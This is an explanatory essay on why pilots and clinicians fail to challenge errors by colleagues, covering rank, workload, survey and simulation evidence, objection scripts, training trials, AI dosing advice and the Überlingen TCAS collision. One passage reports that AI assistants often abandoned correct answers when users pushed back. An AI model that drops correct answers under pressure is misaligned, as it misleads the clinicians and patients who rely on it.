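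The Board cites a survey of 249 British airline pilots in which nearly 40% of first officers said they had more than once failed to tell a captain about a safety concern. Their reasons included avoiding conflict and deferring to the captain's experience. The Flight Safety Foundation dates this survey to 1992, but it was presented in 1983, when crew resource management was still new.

Decades of such training have not removed the problem. Perkins (2022), in *The Persistence of Safety Silence*, surveyed 822 airline pilots, and two-thirds said that as first officers they hesitated one to ten times a year to raise a safety concern. Hesitating is milder than staying silent, and the two surveys asked different questions, so they cannot show whether first officers have become more willing to speak. They also don't show what share of concerns goes unspoken, since the 40% could include both pilots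 who kept quiet twice in a career and pilots who do so every month.

### Rank or workload

The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 cases in the 1994 study, although captains and first officers usually take turns. Captains are more likely to fly in bad weather, and they normally steer on the ground. When the NTSB left out the cases where such circumstances might explain why the captain was flying, the captain was still flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If the two pilots had taken equal turns, the captain would be flying in at least 13 of 15 cases by chance about once in 270 times. The NTSB nevertheless drew no conclusion from this imbalance.

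One explanation is rank, since a first officer has to correct a superior when the captain flies. But the less experienced pilot is then also the one monitoring, and may not see the mistake, while the captain has to both fly the aircraft and make the decisions. In a simulator experiment that the NTSB cites, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying than when the first officer was.

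*Role Playing* (Werfelman, 2018) describes a review by Stuart Beveridge and colleagues of 18 studies on how the division of roles affects a crew. One of the studies, from 2010, found that captains and first officers were equally unlikely, when flying, to challenge errors by the pilot monitoring. If rank alone decided who speaks up, captains should have challenged first officers more often than first officers challenged captains. Beveridge and colleagues suggest that the pilot flying may be too busy to check the other pilot's work.

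The 2010 result does not rule out rank as a cause of the accidents in the NTSB study, because it concerns captains challenging first officers. In most of those accidents, the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring. A first officer who has time to watch may fail to correct a captain for a different reason than a busy captain fails to correct a first officer.

The review also found evidence for the other explanations. Captains detected errors at a higher rate than first officers, which suggests that experience matters. In a 1998 study, pilots monitoring were more assertive about a threat from outside the aircraft than about problems that might have required them to challenge the pilot flying. Embarrassment would explain that difference, since warning a captain about a storm does not accuse anyone, but workload would not obviously explain it. Beveridge and colleagues conclude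 that rank still matters after allowing for workload and skill, and that having the captain fly creates more obstacles for the crew.

If they are right, an airline could reduce all three problems by having the first officer fly more often in difficult conditions. The more experienced pilot would then monitor, have more attention to spare for decisions, and be correcting someone junior. But the first officer would be flying when the aircraft was hardest to handle. This arrangement also does not guarantee a challenge. At Lubbock, the first officer was flying when the captain dismissed her question.

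### What hospital staff say they would do

In a survey, researchers can vary one circumstance while holding the others fixed, which they cannot do with accident files. Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, asked 1,013 cancer-care staff, mostly nurses in Switzerland, how they would respond to a colleague's mistake. Each person read four short cases. In one, a supervisor failed to check a prescription properly. In the others, a colleague forgot to disinfect their hands, broke a safety rule when preparing medication, or broke one during a lumbar puncture, in which a needle goes into the lower spine.

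Each case had eight versions, made by varying three details between two options each, such as whether the doctor was senior or junior, or whether the patient was paying attention. People read a randomly chosen version and then rated, from 1 to 7, the possible harm, their discomfort about speaking up, how hard it was to decide how to react, and how likely they were to speak up.

Schwappach and Gehring counted an answer above 4 as willingness to speak up. Between 45% and 96% of people were willing, depending on the version. Hand disinfection had the lowest average, at 68%, and medication preparation the highest, at 90%. People rated the possible harm from missed disinfection about the same as in the other three cases (all between 5.6 and 5.8), and the disinfection rule is clear. Crews in the NTSB's cases seemed to let fewer procedural mistakes pass than bad decisions, but a clear rule evidently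 doesn't make it easy to correct a colleague when doing so embarrasses them in front of a patient.

The randomised details had uneven effects. The figures below are changes in the 7-point answer.

| Detail | Case | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Several colleagues present | Prescription | −0.37 |
| Several colleagues present | Hand disinfection | No clear effect |
| Patient present and attentive | Hand disinfection | −0.28 |
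| Patient present and attentive | Lumbar puncture | No clear effect |
| Senior rather than junior doctor | Lumbar puncture | −0.33 |
| Senior rather than junior nurse | Medication preparation | No clear effect |
| Doctor rather than nurse | Hand disinfection | −0.21 |
| More dangerous drug | Prescription | +0.19 |

The volunteer's dilemma and the fear of humiliating a supervisor in public both predict that people will speak up less when more colleagues are present. Bystanders made no clear difference to the answers about hand disinfection, so neither explanation can apply in every situation. Seniority also seems to matter more among doctors than among nurses.

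The researchers probably underestimated these effects. Their regression, a statistical model that estimates each factor's effect while holding the others fixed, included people's ratings of harm, discomfort and difficulty. If a senior doctor's presence makes people uncomfortable and the discomfort keeps them quiet, that loss is counted as an effect of discomfort, and the −0.33 for seniority excludes it.

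For the ratings themselves, the model gives

change in likelihood = 0.178 × change in harm − 0.149 × change in discomfort − 0.296 × change in difficulty

If a nurse's answer is 6 and the possible harm rises by 3 points, the model adds 0.53, for an answer of 6.53. If her discomfort also rises by 4 points, the model subtracts 0.60, which more than cancels the increase from greater harm. If deciding how to react also becomes 4 points harder, the model subtracts another 1.18, for an answer of about 4.75. No increase in harm could offset that last change alone, because it would take 6.6 points and the scale spans only 6.

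A one-point difference in perceived harm has a slightly larger effect than a one-point difference in discomfort. But nearly everyone thought the cases were harmful, while discomfort ratings varied much more. A difference of one standard deviation changes the predicted likelihood of speaking up by about 0.25 for harm, 0.31 for discomfort and 0.57 for difficulty. In these cases, a nurse's ratings of discomfort and difficulty are therefore better predictors of whether she expects to speak up than her rating of harm.

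However, these ratings were not randomly assigned. Someone who has already decided to keep quiet may justify their silence by calling the decision difficult. If so, making the decision easier would help less than the model implies. The model also leaves almost two-thirds of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

Staff with and without management duties rated the potential harm almost identically. But those without management duties found speaking up more uncomfortable and the decision harder, and were less likely to say they would speak up. After adjustment for these ratings, management duties made no clear difference to whether staff said they would speak up. This suggests that junior staff see the same danger as their superiors but are held back by discomfort and uncertainty about what to do. If so, reminding them how dangerous an error is would achieve little.

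These answers are all stated intentions. The participants had unlimited time to think, faced no risk of humiliation, and may have wanted to seem responsible. The colleague had made a mistake in every case, so someone who objected to everything would have looked ideal. The study therefore measures willingness to correct errors, but not whether willing people also raise needless objections.

### What students did when a doctor was wrong

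Simulated emergencies come closer to real behaviour. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021) tested 40 trainee respiratory therapists, who treat breathing problems, and 19 trainee paramedics. Each student helped an actor playing a senior physician who repeatedly failed to put a breathing tube into a mannequin. As the patient's oxygen level fell, the actor kept trying whatever the student did, and brushed off questions and offers of help. He was also meant to say, "It's ultimately my responsibility for what happens here". The students believed the study was about personality and learning.

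Of the 59 students, 38 directly challenged the doctor, for instance by saying that he had to stop or by moving in to give the patient oxygen. The other 21, more than a third, did not, although observers judged from the recordings that every student had realised the patient was in danger. The NTSB could not tell from its accident files whether people who failed to challenge an error had noticed it.

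Most of the 21 still said something. These students made an average of four questions or suggestions, which Violato and colleagues did not count as direct challenges. They also read the oxygen level aloud five times on average, compared with three times for the students who did challenge. One told the doctor that a level of 74% was "a little low". In the simulation in *Facing hierarchy*, some of the eight trainee obstetricians likewise just reported the clinical facts when their supervisor made a dangerous decision. A doctor who was listening might have taken the hint, but the actor had been told to ignore it.

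The doctor's claim of responsibility made some students back away from the bed. Others used it to argue back, including one who replied that "we're all responsible for the patient's condition". Of the 49 students who heard the full claim, 28 still challenged him directly and 21 never did. This does not show that the claim silenced those 21, because ten other students challenged him before he could finish it, so the students who heard it in full were already the slower ones to speak up.

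Students in the experiment who had written a week earlier about the harm that obedience can do were no more likely to challenge. For half the students, an actor played the patient's distressed sister, who asked questions and pleaded with the doctor. The researchers expected this distraction to make challenges rarer, but it did not.

| Students | Challenged directly with the sister present | Challenged directly without her |
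|---|---|---|
| Respiratory therapy | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Paramedic | 8 of 9 | 7 of 10 |

Among the respiratory therapy students, the sister's presence nearly tripled the number of challenges. Her presence was a poor test of distraction, because she also showed how alarming the situation was and questioned the doctor herself, which may have made it easier for a student to join in. Cancer-care staff said that an attentive patient would make them less likely to mention missed hand disinfection. The results may differ because speaking up would have alarmed a calm patient, whereas the sister was already alarmed.

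The students had practised speaking up in a training exercise about three weeks earlier, which may have raised the figure of 38 out of 59. But they were also beginners facing an actor told not to listen, which may have lowered it. The sessions in which they challenged him lasted 77 seconds on average, a long time for a patient running out of oxygen.

A senior colleague can change these results considerably with a few words beforehand. In a 2014 experiment by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues, a surgeon either encouraged or discouraged questions from 55 medical students, and later gave them a wrong instruction during simulated surgery. Of the students who had been encouraged, 82% spoke up, compared with 30% of those who had been discouraged. The surgeon had the same rank in both groups, so the difference apparently came from what the students had learned about how the surgeon was likely to react.

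### When speaking up seems pointless

People may also keep quiet because they think nobody will act on what they say. In the challenge threshold, this is a low chance that a challenge corrects the error, and it can silence someone who has nothing to fear. Three surveys asked respondents about this belief and how often they had spoken up or held back in the previous four weeks. *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation* (Niederhauser and Schwappach, 2022) surveyed 471 staff at Swiss rehabilitation clinics. *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals* (Schwappach and Niederhauser, 2019) surveyed 817 staff at Swiss psychiatric hospitals. *Speaking up culture of medical students within an academic teaching hospital* (Schwappach, Sendlhofer and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 326 students in Austria.

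| At least once in four weeks | Rehabilitation staff | Psychiatric staff | Medical students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a specific safety concern | 81% | 65% | 67% |
| Raised a specific concern | 83% | 72% | 47% |
| Chose not to raise a specific concern | 41% | 25% | 61% |
| Prevented an incident by speaking up | 58% | 44% | 23% |

Many people must have both spoken up and held back in the same month, which fits Schwappach and Gehring's finding that the situation matters a great deal. The percentages don't show what share of concerns went unspoken, because someone who raised nine concerns and withheld one appears in both rows. Fewer than a third of the rehabilitation staff who received the survey answered it, as did fewer than a quarter of those in the other two groups. The people who answered may care more about safety than their colleagues who didn't.

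The rehabilitation staff's most common reason for not speaking up was that it would be ineffective, which 38% mentioned. Another 26% mentioned the presence of patients, and 25% said they could not predict how the other person would react. Nurses and therapists mentioned futility more often than doctors did. Among the medical students, the most common barrier was an unpredictable reaction, at 69%, and between 36% and 48% mentioned each of four other barriers, including futility. Students move to a new unit every four weeks, so they rarely get to know how a senior doctor takes criticism, whereas permanent staff have had time to learn this and to find out who never listens.

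The belief that speaking up is useless seems too pessimistic as a general rule. More than half of the rehabilitation staff said they had prevented at least one incident in the past month by raising a concern. They may have overestimated their effect, since nobody checked what would have happened otherwise. But the frustration they reported was partly about having to remind colleagues of the same rules repeatedly. A nurse can be right that another reminder won't change a colleague's habits and still be wrong to expect him to ignore a warning that a syringe holds the wrong drug.

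Schwappach and Gehring tested a form of futility by telling some participants that the colleague had broken the same rule before and that staff had already discussed it. This sign that an earlier attempt had failed lowered the stated likelihood of speaking up by 0.28 points for medication preparation but had no clear effect for the lumbar puncture. At Lubbock, and in a 1996 crash at Houston that the NTSB compares with it, the first officer raised the idea of going around, the captain refused, and the first officer did not challenge the refusal.

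The surveys are less clear about rank. In the psychiatric hospitals, staff with management duties reported speaking up slightly more often than others and holding back slightly less. In the rehabilitation clinics, rank made no difference to what staff said they had done. But when they read a hypothetical case in which a senior physician forgot to disinfect his hands, those with management duties said they were more likely to speak up. Managers may overestimate how readily they would speak up, or they may encounter fewer situations that call for it. Either way, hypothetical cases may exaggerate the effect of rank on what people do.

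They may also understate how hard speaking up is for beginners. The medical students read a similar case about hand disinfection and rated their likelihood of speaking up at only 2.3 out of 7, compared with an average of 5.1 among the cancer-care staff. The students were more uncomfortable, at 6.0 against 3.9, and thought the harm somewhat less severe. According to the regression from the cancer-care study, those two differences should lower the likelihood by only about half a point, but the actual gap was 2.8 points. The cases were not identical, and the students did not rate how hard it was to decide what to do, which had the largest effect among the staff. Even so, a regression fitted to experienced nurses evidently cannot predict how likely a student is to speak up to an attending physician.

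## How challenges are worded, received and trained

Once the junior doctor decides to object, she has to word her objection so that the senior doctor understands it before the drug starts. "That's a lot for someone her size" and "stop the pump" can express the same doubt, but the senior doctor could take the first for a passing remark. Linguists call such softening mitigation, and it makes a request less likely to offend but easier to miss.

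### Hints and commands

Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, gave 157 pilots from three US airlines eight written incidents and asked them to write down exactly what they would say. In one incident, the other pilot was flying towards a storm that radar showed 25 miles ahead. Captains had to correct a first officer, and first officers a captain. The researchers sorted the answers into the types below. The ward versions are invented.

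| Type | In the cockpit | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | "Halve the dose." |
| Crew obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | "We need to correct the weight before we start." |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." | "Let's check the weight." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | "What dose would you like to start with?" |
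| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | "I think a lower dose would be wise." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | "That's a lot for someone her size." |
| Statement of own action | "I am going to get a clearance to deviate." | "I'm going to correct the weight." |
| Request for permission | "You want me to ask for clearance to deviate?" | "Do you want me to check the weight?" |

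Captains mostly gave commands and first officers mostly hinted. Both became more direct in more dangerous situations. Commands rose from 47% to 63% of captains' requests. *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, Fischer's fuller report on the same research, shows that the three most direct types of request together rose from 24% to 47% among first officers. But hints remained the first officers' most common choice even in danger. They also hinted more when the captain had made a serious, embarrassing mistake than when the captain had overlooked something.

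A hint leaves the decision to the captain, and Fischer suggests that first officers expect a captain who sees the problem to fix it. But the captain may not recognise the remark as a request, or may mistake politeness for indecision. First officers do not always hint. When 376 pilots from three European countries did the same task, the gap between the ranks was smaller, and one group of first officers switched mainly to commands in dangerous situations. In a small comparison of men and women, wording varied with rank but mostly not with gender.

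Fischer and Orasanu then asked 63 pilots to rate how effective each type would be if the other pilot said it to them. Captains and first officers both rated crew obligation statements above commands, even in dangerous situations. Adding a reason raised the rating without making the request seem any less direct. Captains also rated a first officer's hints above commands and requests for permission. The first officer at Lubbock, who asked "should I go around?", used one of the forms that captains rated lowest.

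The high rating for hints may overstate how well they work. The pilots read each sentence at leisure and knew the speaker wanted something from them, which a busy captain may not realise. The researchers also defined an effective message as one that kept a good atmosphere in the crew, which put commands at a disadvantage. The ratings are better evidence that pilots accept "we need to" from a junior colleague than that a captain will understand a hint.

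### When a hint feels like enough

The eight trainee obstetricians in *Facing hierarchy* faced a fetal heart tracing that called for an urgent caesarean section, while their supervisor, played by a more senior trainee, took no action. In interviews afterwards, they described three ways of responding. Some passed on the findings without trying to change the decision. Others chose and framed the facts so that the supervisor would reach the right conclusion without being told, and one of them deliberately avoided phrases like "this baby might die". The most direct insisted on the operation. One imagined saying, "Well we're moving her back now", and leaving the supervisor to operate or call in another doctor.

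The reasons they gave themselves after an unsuccessful attempt are more worrying than their mild wording. One said that a trainee who can't convince the supervisor should back out, because the supervisor then takes full responsibility. Another reasoned that operating half an hour earlier would probably have made no difference. Eight interviews can't show how common such thinking is, but someone who feels she has done her duty by mentioning a problem will stop after one hint, even if no one understood it.

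### Scripts for objecting

Scripts give people ready-made words for raising a concern and a next step if the first attempt fails. Robert Besco, a retired airline captain, developed PACE in the 1990s. Its four steps are probe, alert, challenge and emergency. CUS stands for "I'm concerned", "I'm uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue". Under the two-challenge rule, a person who gets no adequate response voices the concern a second time and then escalates.

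CUS and the two-challenge rule are both part of TeamSTEPPS, a US government programme that teaches teamwork to health staff. *Intraoperative Tension Pneumothorax in a Trauma Patient* (Okano, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the order in which the programme recommends using them. A doctor first states the problem and a solution firmly and respectfully. If the other person ignores this, she repeats it and makes sure they heard. If that also fails, she uses CUS or goes to a supervisor.

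*Speaking up for patient safety* (Weiss, 2014) describes a version of the two-challenge rule in which each challenge combines an observation with an open question. In the training example, a doctor plans a spinal anaesthetic for a patient with a platelet count of 15,000, which means her blood clots poorly. The challenger mentions the count, says she learned that it should be at least 100,000, and asks the doctor to explain. If the challenger is mistaken, the question gives the doctor a chance to correct her.

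The table below applies all three scripts to the ward, where the junior doctor has found that the AI used a weight of 100 kilos for a woman who weighs 50. The times are estimates that assume the doctor speaks at 150 words a minute, an ordinary rate, and waits three seconds for a reply before each new step.

| Script | Step | What the junior doctor says | Seconds from the start until she has said it |
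|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Probe | "What weight is that dose based on?" | 3 |
| | Alert | "It's used 100 kilos. She weighs 50, so the dose is double." | 11 |
| | Challenge | "Please don't start it until we've corrected the weight." | 18 |
| | Emergency | "Stop the pump!" | 22 |
| CUS | Concerned | "I'm concerned about this dose." | 2 |
| | Uncomfortable | "I'm uncomfortable starting it with the wrong weight." | 8 |
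| | Safety issue | "This is a safety issue. Please stop." | 14 |
| Two-challenge rule | First challenge | "The AI used 100 kilos and she weighs 50. What do you think?" | 6 |
| | Second challenge | "She weighs 50, so this dose is double. Can we correct it first?" | 14 |
| | Escalation | She starts calling another senior doctor | 17 |

If the drug will start in ten seconds, she can't finish any of these scripts. She should try a gentle step only if she would still have time to stop the pump after it failed. The probe and the wait for an answer take about six seconds, and saying "stop the pump" takes one more, for a total of seven. Starting with the alert instead takes just over nine. She has time for the probe or the alert but not both, and she should start with the alert because she has already read the chart and would learn nothing new from the probe. With less than seven seconds, she should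 stop the pump first and explain afterwards.

Stopping first makes sense here because a needless stop delays treatment by a few seconds, while a double dose could do far more harm. It would be a bad habit where interrupting is itself dangerous, such as when a pilot is following a resolution advisory. If she had a minute to spare and only a vague feeling that the dose was high, the probe would be the right way to start, because even a very slight suspicion justifies a quick question.

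CUS is quick to say, but its set phrases describe the speaker's feelings and not what is wrong, so the speaker still has to explain the problem. The phrases work best among colleagues who have learned to treat them as a warning. The two-challenge rule is most useful when the first challenge is refused. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the first officer at Lubbock felt afterwards that she should have called for a go-around again. The rule might have prompted her to do so.

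People also have to remember the script when they are busiest. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, observed crews on 60 airline flights. Airlines prescribe the wording of standard callouts, such as the one pilots make 1,000 feet before an assigned altitude, and pilots have no reason to feel embarrassed making them. Crews still left out callouts 211 times, and their monitoring tended to lapse when flying the aircraft took most of their attention.

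### How the other person responds

The junior doctor needs to know whether the senior doctor has understood her. If the senior doctor replies, "Wrong weight, holding the pump", which takes about two seconds, she then knows she can stop objecting. If the reply is "It's fine", she can't tell whether the senior doctor has already checked the weight or hasn't listened. A refusal with a reason is much more useful. If the senior doctor says, "I weighed her myself this morning, and the chart is wrong", the junior doctor has new evidence and should probably let the infusion start.

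Weiss, Morrison and Szyld (2023), in *I like what you are saying, but only if i feel safe*, report that healthcare staff saw a colleague's speaking up as a greater contribution to the team when they felt psychologically safe, meaning they believed the team wouldn't punish people for taking interpersonal risks. A senior doctor who lacks that belief may therefore undervalue a sound objection.

Rudeness can impair performance as well as willingness to speak. Cheney's *Incivility in Operating Rooms Associated with Diminished Clinical Performance* describes an experiment in which trainee anaesthetists dealt with heavy bleeding in a simulated operation. Those who worked with an impatient surgeon performed worse than those who did not. A senior doctor who snaps at a colleague for asking a question may therefore also make errors more likely.

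A pleasant manner may not be enough to bring out objections, however. In a simulated airway emergency, summarised in *Power and conflict* (2015) on the US government patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet, an actor playing a senior anaesthetist made wrong decisions in either a domineering or an inclusive style. *Facing hierarchy* reports that trainees struggled to challenge the decisions in both cases. By contrast, in Barzallo Salazar and colleagues' experiment with medical students, whether the surgeon had encouraged or discouraged questions made a large difference. The two experiments involved different people and tasks, but one possible explanation is that junior people can be surer that a leader wants to hear objections when the leader explicitly invites them than when the leader is only friendly.

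The best wording for encouraging people to speak up may depend on who the leader is addressing. Weiss, Kolbe and colleagues (2018), in *We can do it! Inclusive leader language promotes voice behavior*, studied 126 doctors and nurses in 26 teams managing medical emergencies. Trainee doctors in particular spoke up more when leaders, who were doctors, said "we" more often. Explicit invitations and appreciation were more closely linked to nurses speaking up. In a related analysis in Weiss's thesis, nurses who felt distant from doctors were less inclined to speak up when the leader said "we" often, perhaps because they didn't believe it included them.

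These leaders were not randomly assigned what to say, so the link could run the other way, with leaders saying "we" more often because their teams already talk freely. Still, asking "did anything look wrong to you?" before the pump starts takes less than three seconds, so even a small benefit could justify it.

### Whether training works

Researchers have measured how training affects patients less often than how it affects people's attitudes to speaking up or their behaviour in a simulator. *Simulation-enhanced interprofessional education in surgery* (2026), a review of team training for surgical staff, found 68 studies that evaluated their training. Of these, 32 assessed only participants' opinions of the course, 12 measured behaviour at work, and 4 reported benefits to patients.

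The most discouraging trial is Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues' *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016). It randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists in Boston to take a 50-minute workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and another anaesthetist each created a problem that called for an objection. The 35 who had already taken the workshop did not speak up significantly more than the other 36 about any of the three problems.

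A trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. If half the untrained anaesthetists spoke up, training would have had to raise that share to about 80% for the trial to have a good chance of detecting an effect. The result may also reflect uncertainty about the problem, which participants often named as an obstacle and which better wording does not resolve. They also said that having a script helped, so the workshop may have been too short to make its script a habit.

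Weiss found a more complicated result in pairs of one nurse and one trainee anaesthetist. On five training days, pairs discussed the barriers to speaking up and practised the two-challenge rule. On five others, pairs discussed general teamwork. All the pairs then worked through a simulated emergency in which a higher-ranking colleague proposed or did something harmful.

| Average number of times a person spoke up | Two-challenge training | General teamwork training |
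|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 1.33 | 0.36 |
| Trainee anaesthetists | 1.78 | 2.64 |
| The pair together | 3.11 | 3.00 |

The nurses spoke up more after the two-challenge training, but the doctors spoke up less, so the total for each pair hardly changed. Weiss suggests that the doctors may have held back to give the nurses room to speak. The change could still be an improvement if the nurses noticed different problems than the doctors did. But there were only nine pairs in one group and eleven in the other, the pairs were not randomly assigned, and the difference between nurses and doctors was only just statistically significant.

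The participants' opinions did not predict any of these results. Both groups rated their training as highly useful and later said they made more suggestions at work. A hospital that relied on a questionnaire would have concluded that the two courses worked equally well for everyone.

Reviews are somewhat more encouraging about behaviour. According to AHRQ PSNet, a review of 11 studies found that nurses spoke up more after assertiveness training, although their attitudes and confidence did not improve. *Assertiveness in Nursing* (2025), however, cites four studies in which training did raise nurses' confidence. A 2017 review, also summarised by AHRQ PSNet, judged such training effective for nurses and medical trainees, but none of the studies it covered tested whether patients did better.

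Many of the positive results also come from weak study designs. Most of the studies in *Effectiveness of non-technical skills training for healthcare professionals in emergency departments* (2026) compared staff before and after training without a control group, so practice or a wish to please the trainers could explain part of the gain. Guraya, Ennab and colleagues (2026) read several earlier reviews as showing that improvements are "modest, uneven and difficult to sustain" (*‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’*).

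Aviation has trained crews for longer, but the difference between the ranks remains there too. On the flights Berman and Dismukes observed, monitoring first officers caught 12.1% of the captain's deviations from procedure, while monitoring captains caught 27.9% of the first officer's. The observers could not tell whether a pilot had missed a deviation or had seen it and kept quiet. Many deviations were also minor enough that a sensible pilot might have let them go.

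The trials also could not measure needless objections, because the colleague in Weiss's scenarios, as in the survey of cancer-care staff, was always in the wrong. To find out whether training improves judgement, researchers would need to include cases in which the senior person is right and time is short.

### Objecting to an AI's recommendation

Yuh and colleagues propose extending the two-challenge rule to AI output, but the rule depends on someone acknowledging the objection. If a junior doctor objects to a dose and the senior doctor replies "holding the pump", the junior doctor knows that the person controlling the treatment has understood. A dosing system that only displays a number can't acknowledge her objection. A chatbot could reply that she is right, but the pump would still start if nobody told the senior doctor.

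If a chatbot agrees with a doctor's challenge, that is poor evidence that she was right. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them. Newer models may do this less, but a doctor who objects twice to a correct dose and gets an apology could still reject good advice. She does better to ask for a fact she can check, such as the patient's weight used to calculate the dose. If the system used 100 kilos and the chart lists 50, she has found the error, even if the AI doesn't change its answer.

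She should then address the senior doctor, whose hand is on the pump: "Please hold the pump. The AI used 100 kilos and she weighs 50." If the reply is "it's been right all week", the senior doctor has heard her but hasn't dealt with the weight, so she should raise it again. If that fails, she should escalate to another person, because a second AI that reads the same record would probably repeat the mistake.

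Team members may find it easier to point out an AI's error than a colleague's. Suppose an AI calculates a dose from the wrong weight and a senior doctor approves it. A colleague could say, "We need to correct the weight before we start," which is the kind of crew obligation statement that pilots rated highly. The senior doctor can agree without admitting to a miscalculation, but may still feel criticized for approving the dose. Researchers would have to test whether attributing the error to the data makes the objection more welcome.

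Yuh and colleagues also call for explicit rules on accepting, contesting and overriding AI advice, and for teams to document and justify their decisions. With clear rules, the junior doctor would know whom to call. But if the hospital required a justification only when staff departed from the advice, rejecting a dose would take more effort than accepting it, and this could discourage her even when she was right. In an emergency, the written explanation should wait until the patient is safe.

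If the pump starts by itself after thirty seconds, nobody has to act on the advice, so a team member who disagrees with it may have no one to persuade. Working through all of PACE would take 22 of those seconds, and under the two-challenge rule she would begin her call for help with 13 seconds left. She should press stop and then tell the others why, so that someone can restart the pump quickly if she is wrong about the weight.

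## When people do not follow a correct automated instruction

If the AI's dose is right, pressing stop is a mistake. Aviation has some of the best evidence on this kind of mistake, because airline pilots must normally obey instructions from TCAS, their aircraft's collision-avoidance system, and radar records what they do in response.

### How TCAS gives an instruction

TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, radio devices that report altitude, and estimates how soon each will reach its closest point. It first issues a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") so the crew can look for the other aircraft and prepare. If the risk of collision remains, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", and the cockpit display shows the vertical speed to fly. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The system can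 later strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory. Its advisories never include turns, and they do not take the air traffic controller's instructions into account.

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) describes the standard response to an advisory. The pilot starts the manoeuvre within five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity, which changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet a minute every second. An aircraft in level flight therefore takes about 3.1 seconds to reach the usual 1,500 feet a minute, and gets there within just over eight seconds of the advisory.

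When an aircraft should be climbing at 25 feet a second, a pilot who reacts four seconds late loses about 100 feet of separation. If both crews respond correctly at that speed, the gap between the aircraft grows by 50 feet a second. If one crew does nothing, it grows by 25 feet a second. If that crew moves the wrong way at the same speed, the gap doesn't grow at all, even though the other crew responded correctly.

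Pilots may decline a collision avoidance advisory only on narrow grounds. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2020), by the airline trade association IATA and Europe's air traffic management organisation EUROCONTROL, tells pilots to follow an advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in wind) or nearby terrain take precedence over the advisory. According to Londner and Moss's *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (2017), US guidance also lets crews decline when they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can stay safely apart from it. The international pilots' association IFALPA is more cautious. It warns that the aircraft a crew can see may not be the one on the display, FlightGlobal reports.

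### Two authorities at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Zurich air traffic control was handling both. The times below come from the official German investigation, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
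|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend | |
| 36 | "Climb, climb", as the crew begins to descend | "Descend, descend"; the pilot complies |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | "Increase descent" |
| 13 | | The crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't take it in |
| 8 | "Increase climb" | |

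All 71 people died. A copilot on the Tupolev, who had no assigned role on the flight and sat behind the other pilots, had objected that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?", and pointed out the instruction again when it became "increase climb". The BFU judged that his remarks were not assertive enough to make the pilot in command reconsider. The navigator had remarked that the other aircraft would pass beneath them, which was a reason not to descend.

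The commander's decision is understandable. The controller had spoken first and urgently, and the aircraft was already descending when the advisory came. The crew's operating manual prohibited manoeuvring against an advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. International rules left pilots free to use their best judgement. The Tupolev's pilots had taken a TCAS course that included no simulator practice, and the commander may not have known that the Boeing would normally receive the opposite instruction.

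The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the advisory. It also blamed the contradictory rules and the Swiss air navigation company, which let one controller work alone at night. The controller was covering two workstations and guiding a third aircraft. His telephone lines were down for maintenance, and he had no visual warning of conflicts.

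The controller's instruction came too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, but the BFU concluded that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. TCAS would presumably also have prevented it if both crews had obeyed. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. A fixed rule lets each crew predict what the other will do, whereas a pilot who weighs each advisory on its merits may reach a sensible conclusion and still collide with an aircraft whose crew is following a different source.

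Such conflicts also occurred outside Überlingen. In a bulletin that same month, EUROCONTROL (2002) described a busy controller who told a Boeing 737 to descend seconds before the oncoming aircraft received a TCAS instruction to descend.

Three months after the collision, the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization to require pilots to follow advisories, whatever a controller tells them before, during or after the advisory. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to an advisory. IATA and EUROCONTROL now include both rules explicitly in their guidance. Controllers were already supposed to stop giving an aircraft manoeuvring instructions once its crew had reported an advisory, but the controller in this collision missed the report. The BFU therefore recommended sending advisories to controllers automatically.

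### How often pilots follow the rule

Michalski and Drozdowski checked compliance using a year of radar data from the busiest parts of European airspace, covering about nine million flight hours. They analysed 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an earlier article on the same study, gives a rate of one advisory every 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years, so most pilots have little experience of them outside a simulator.

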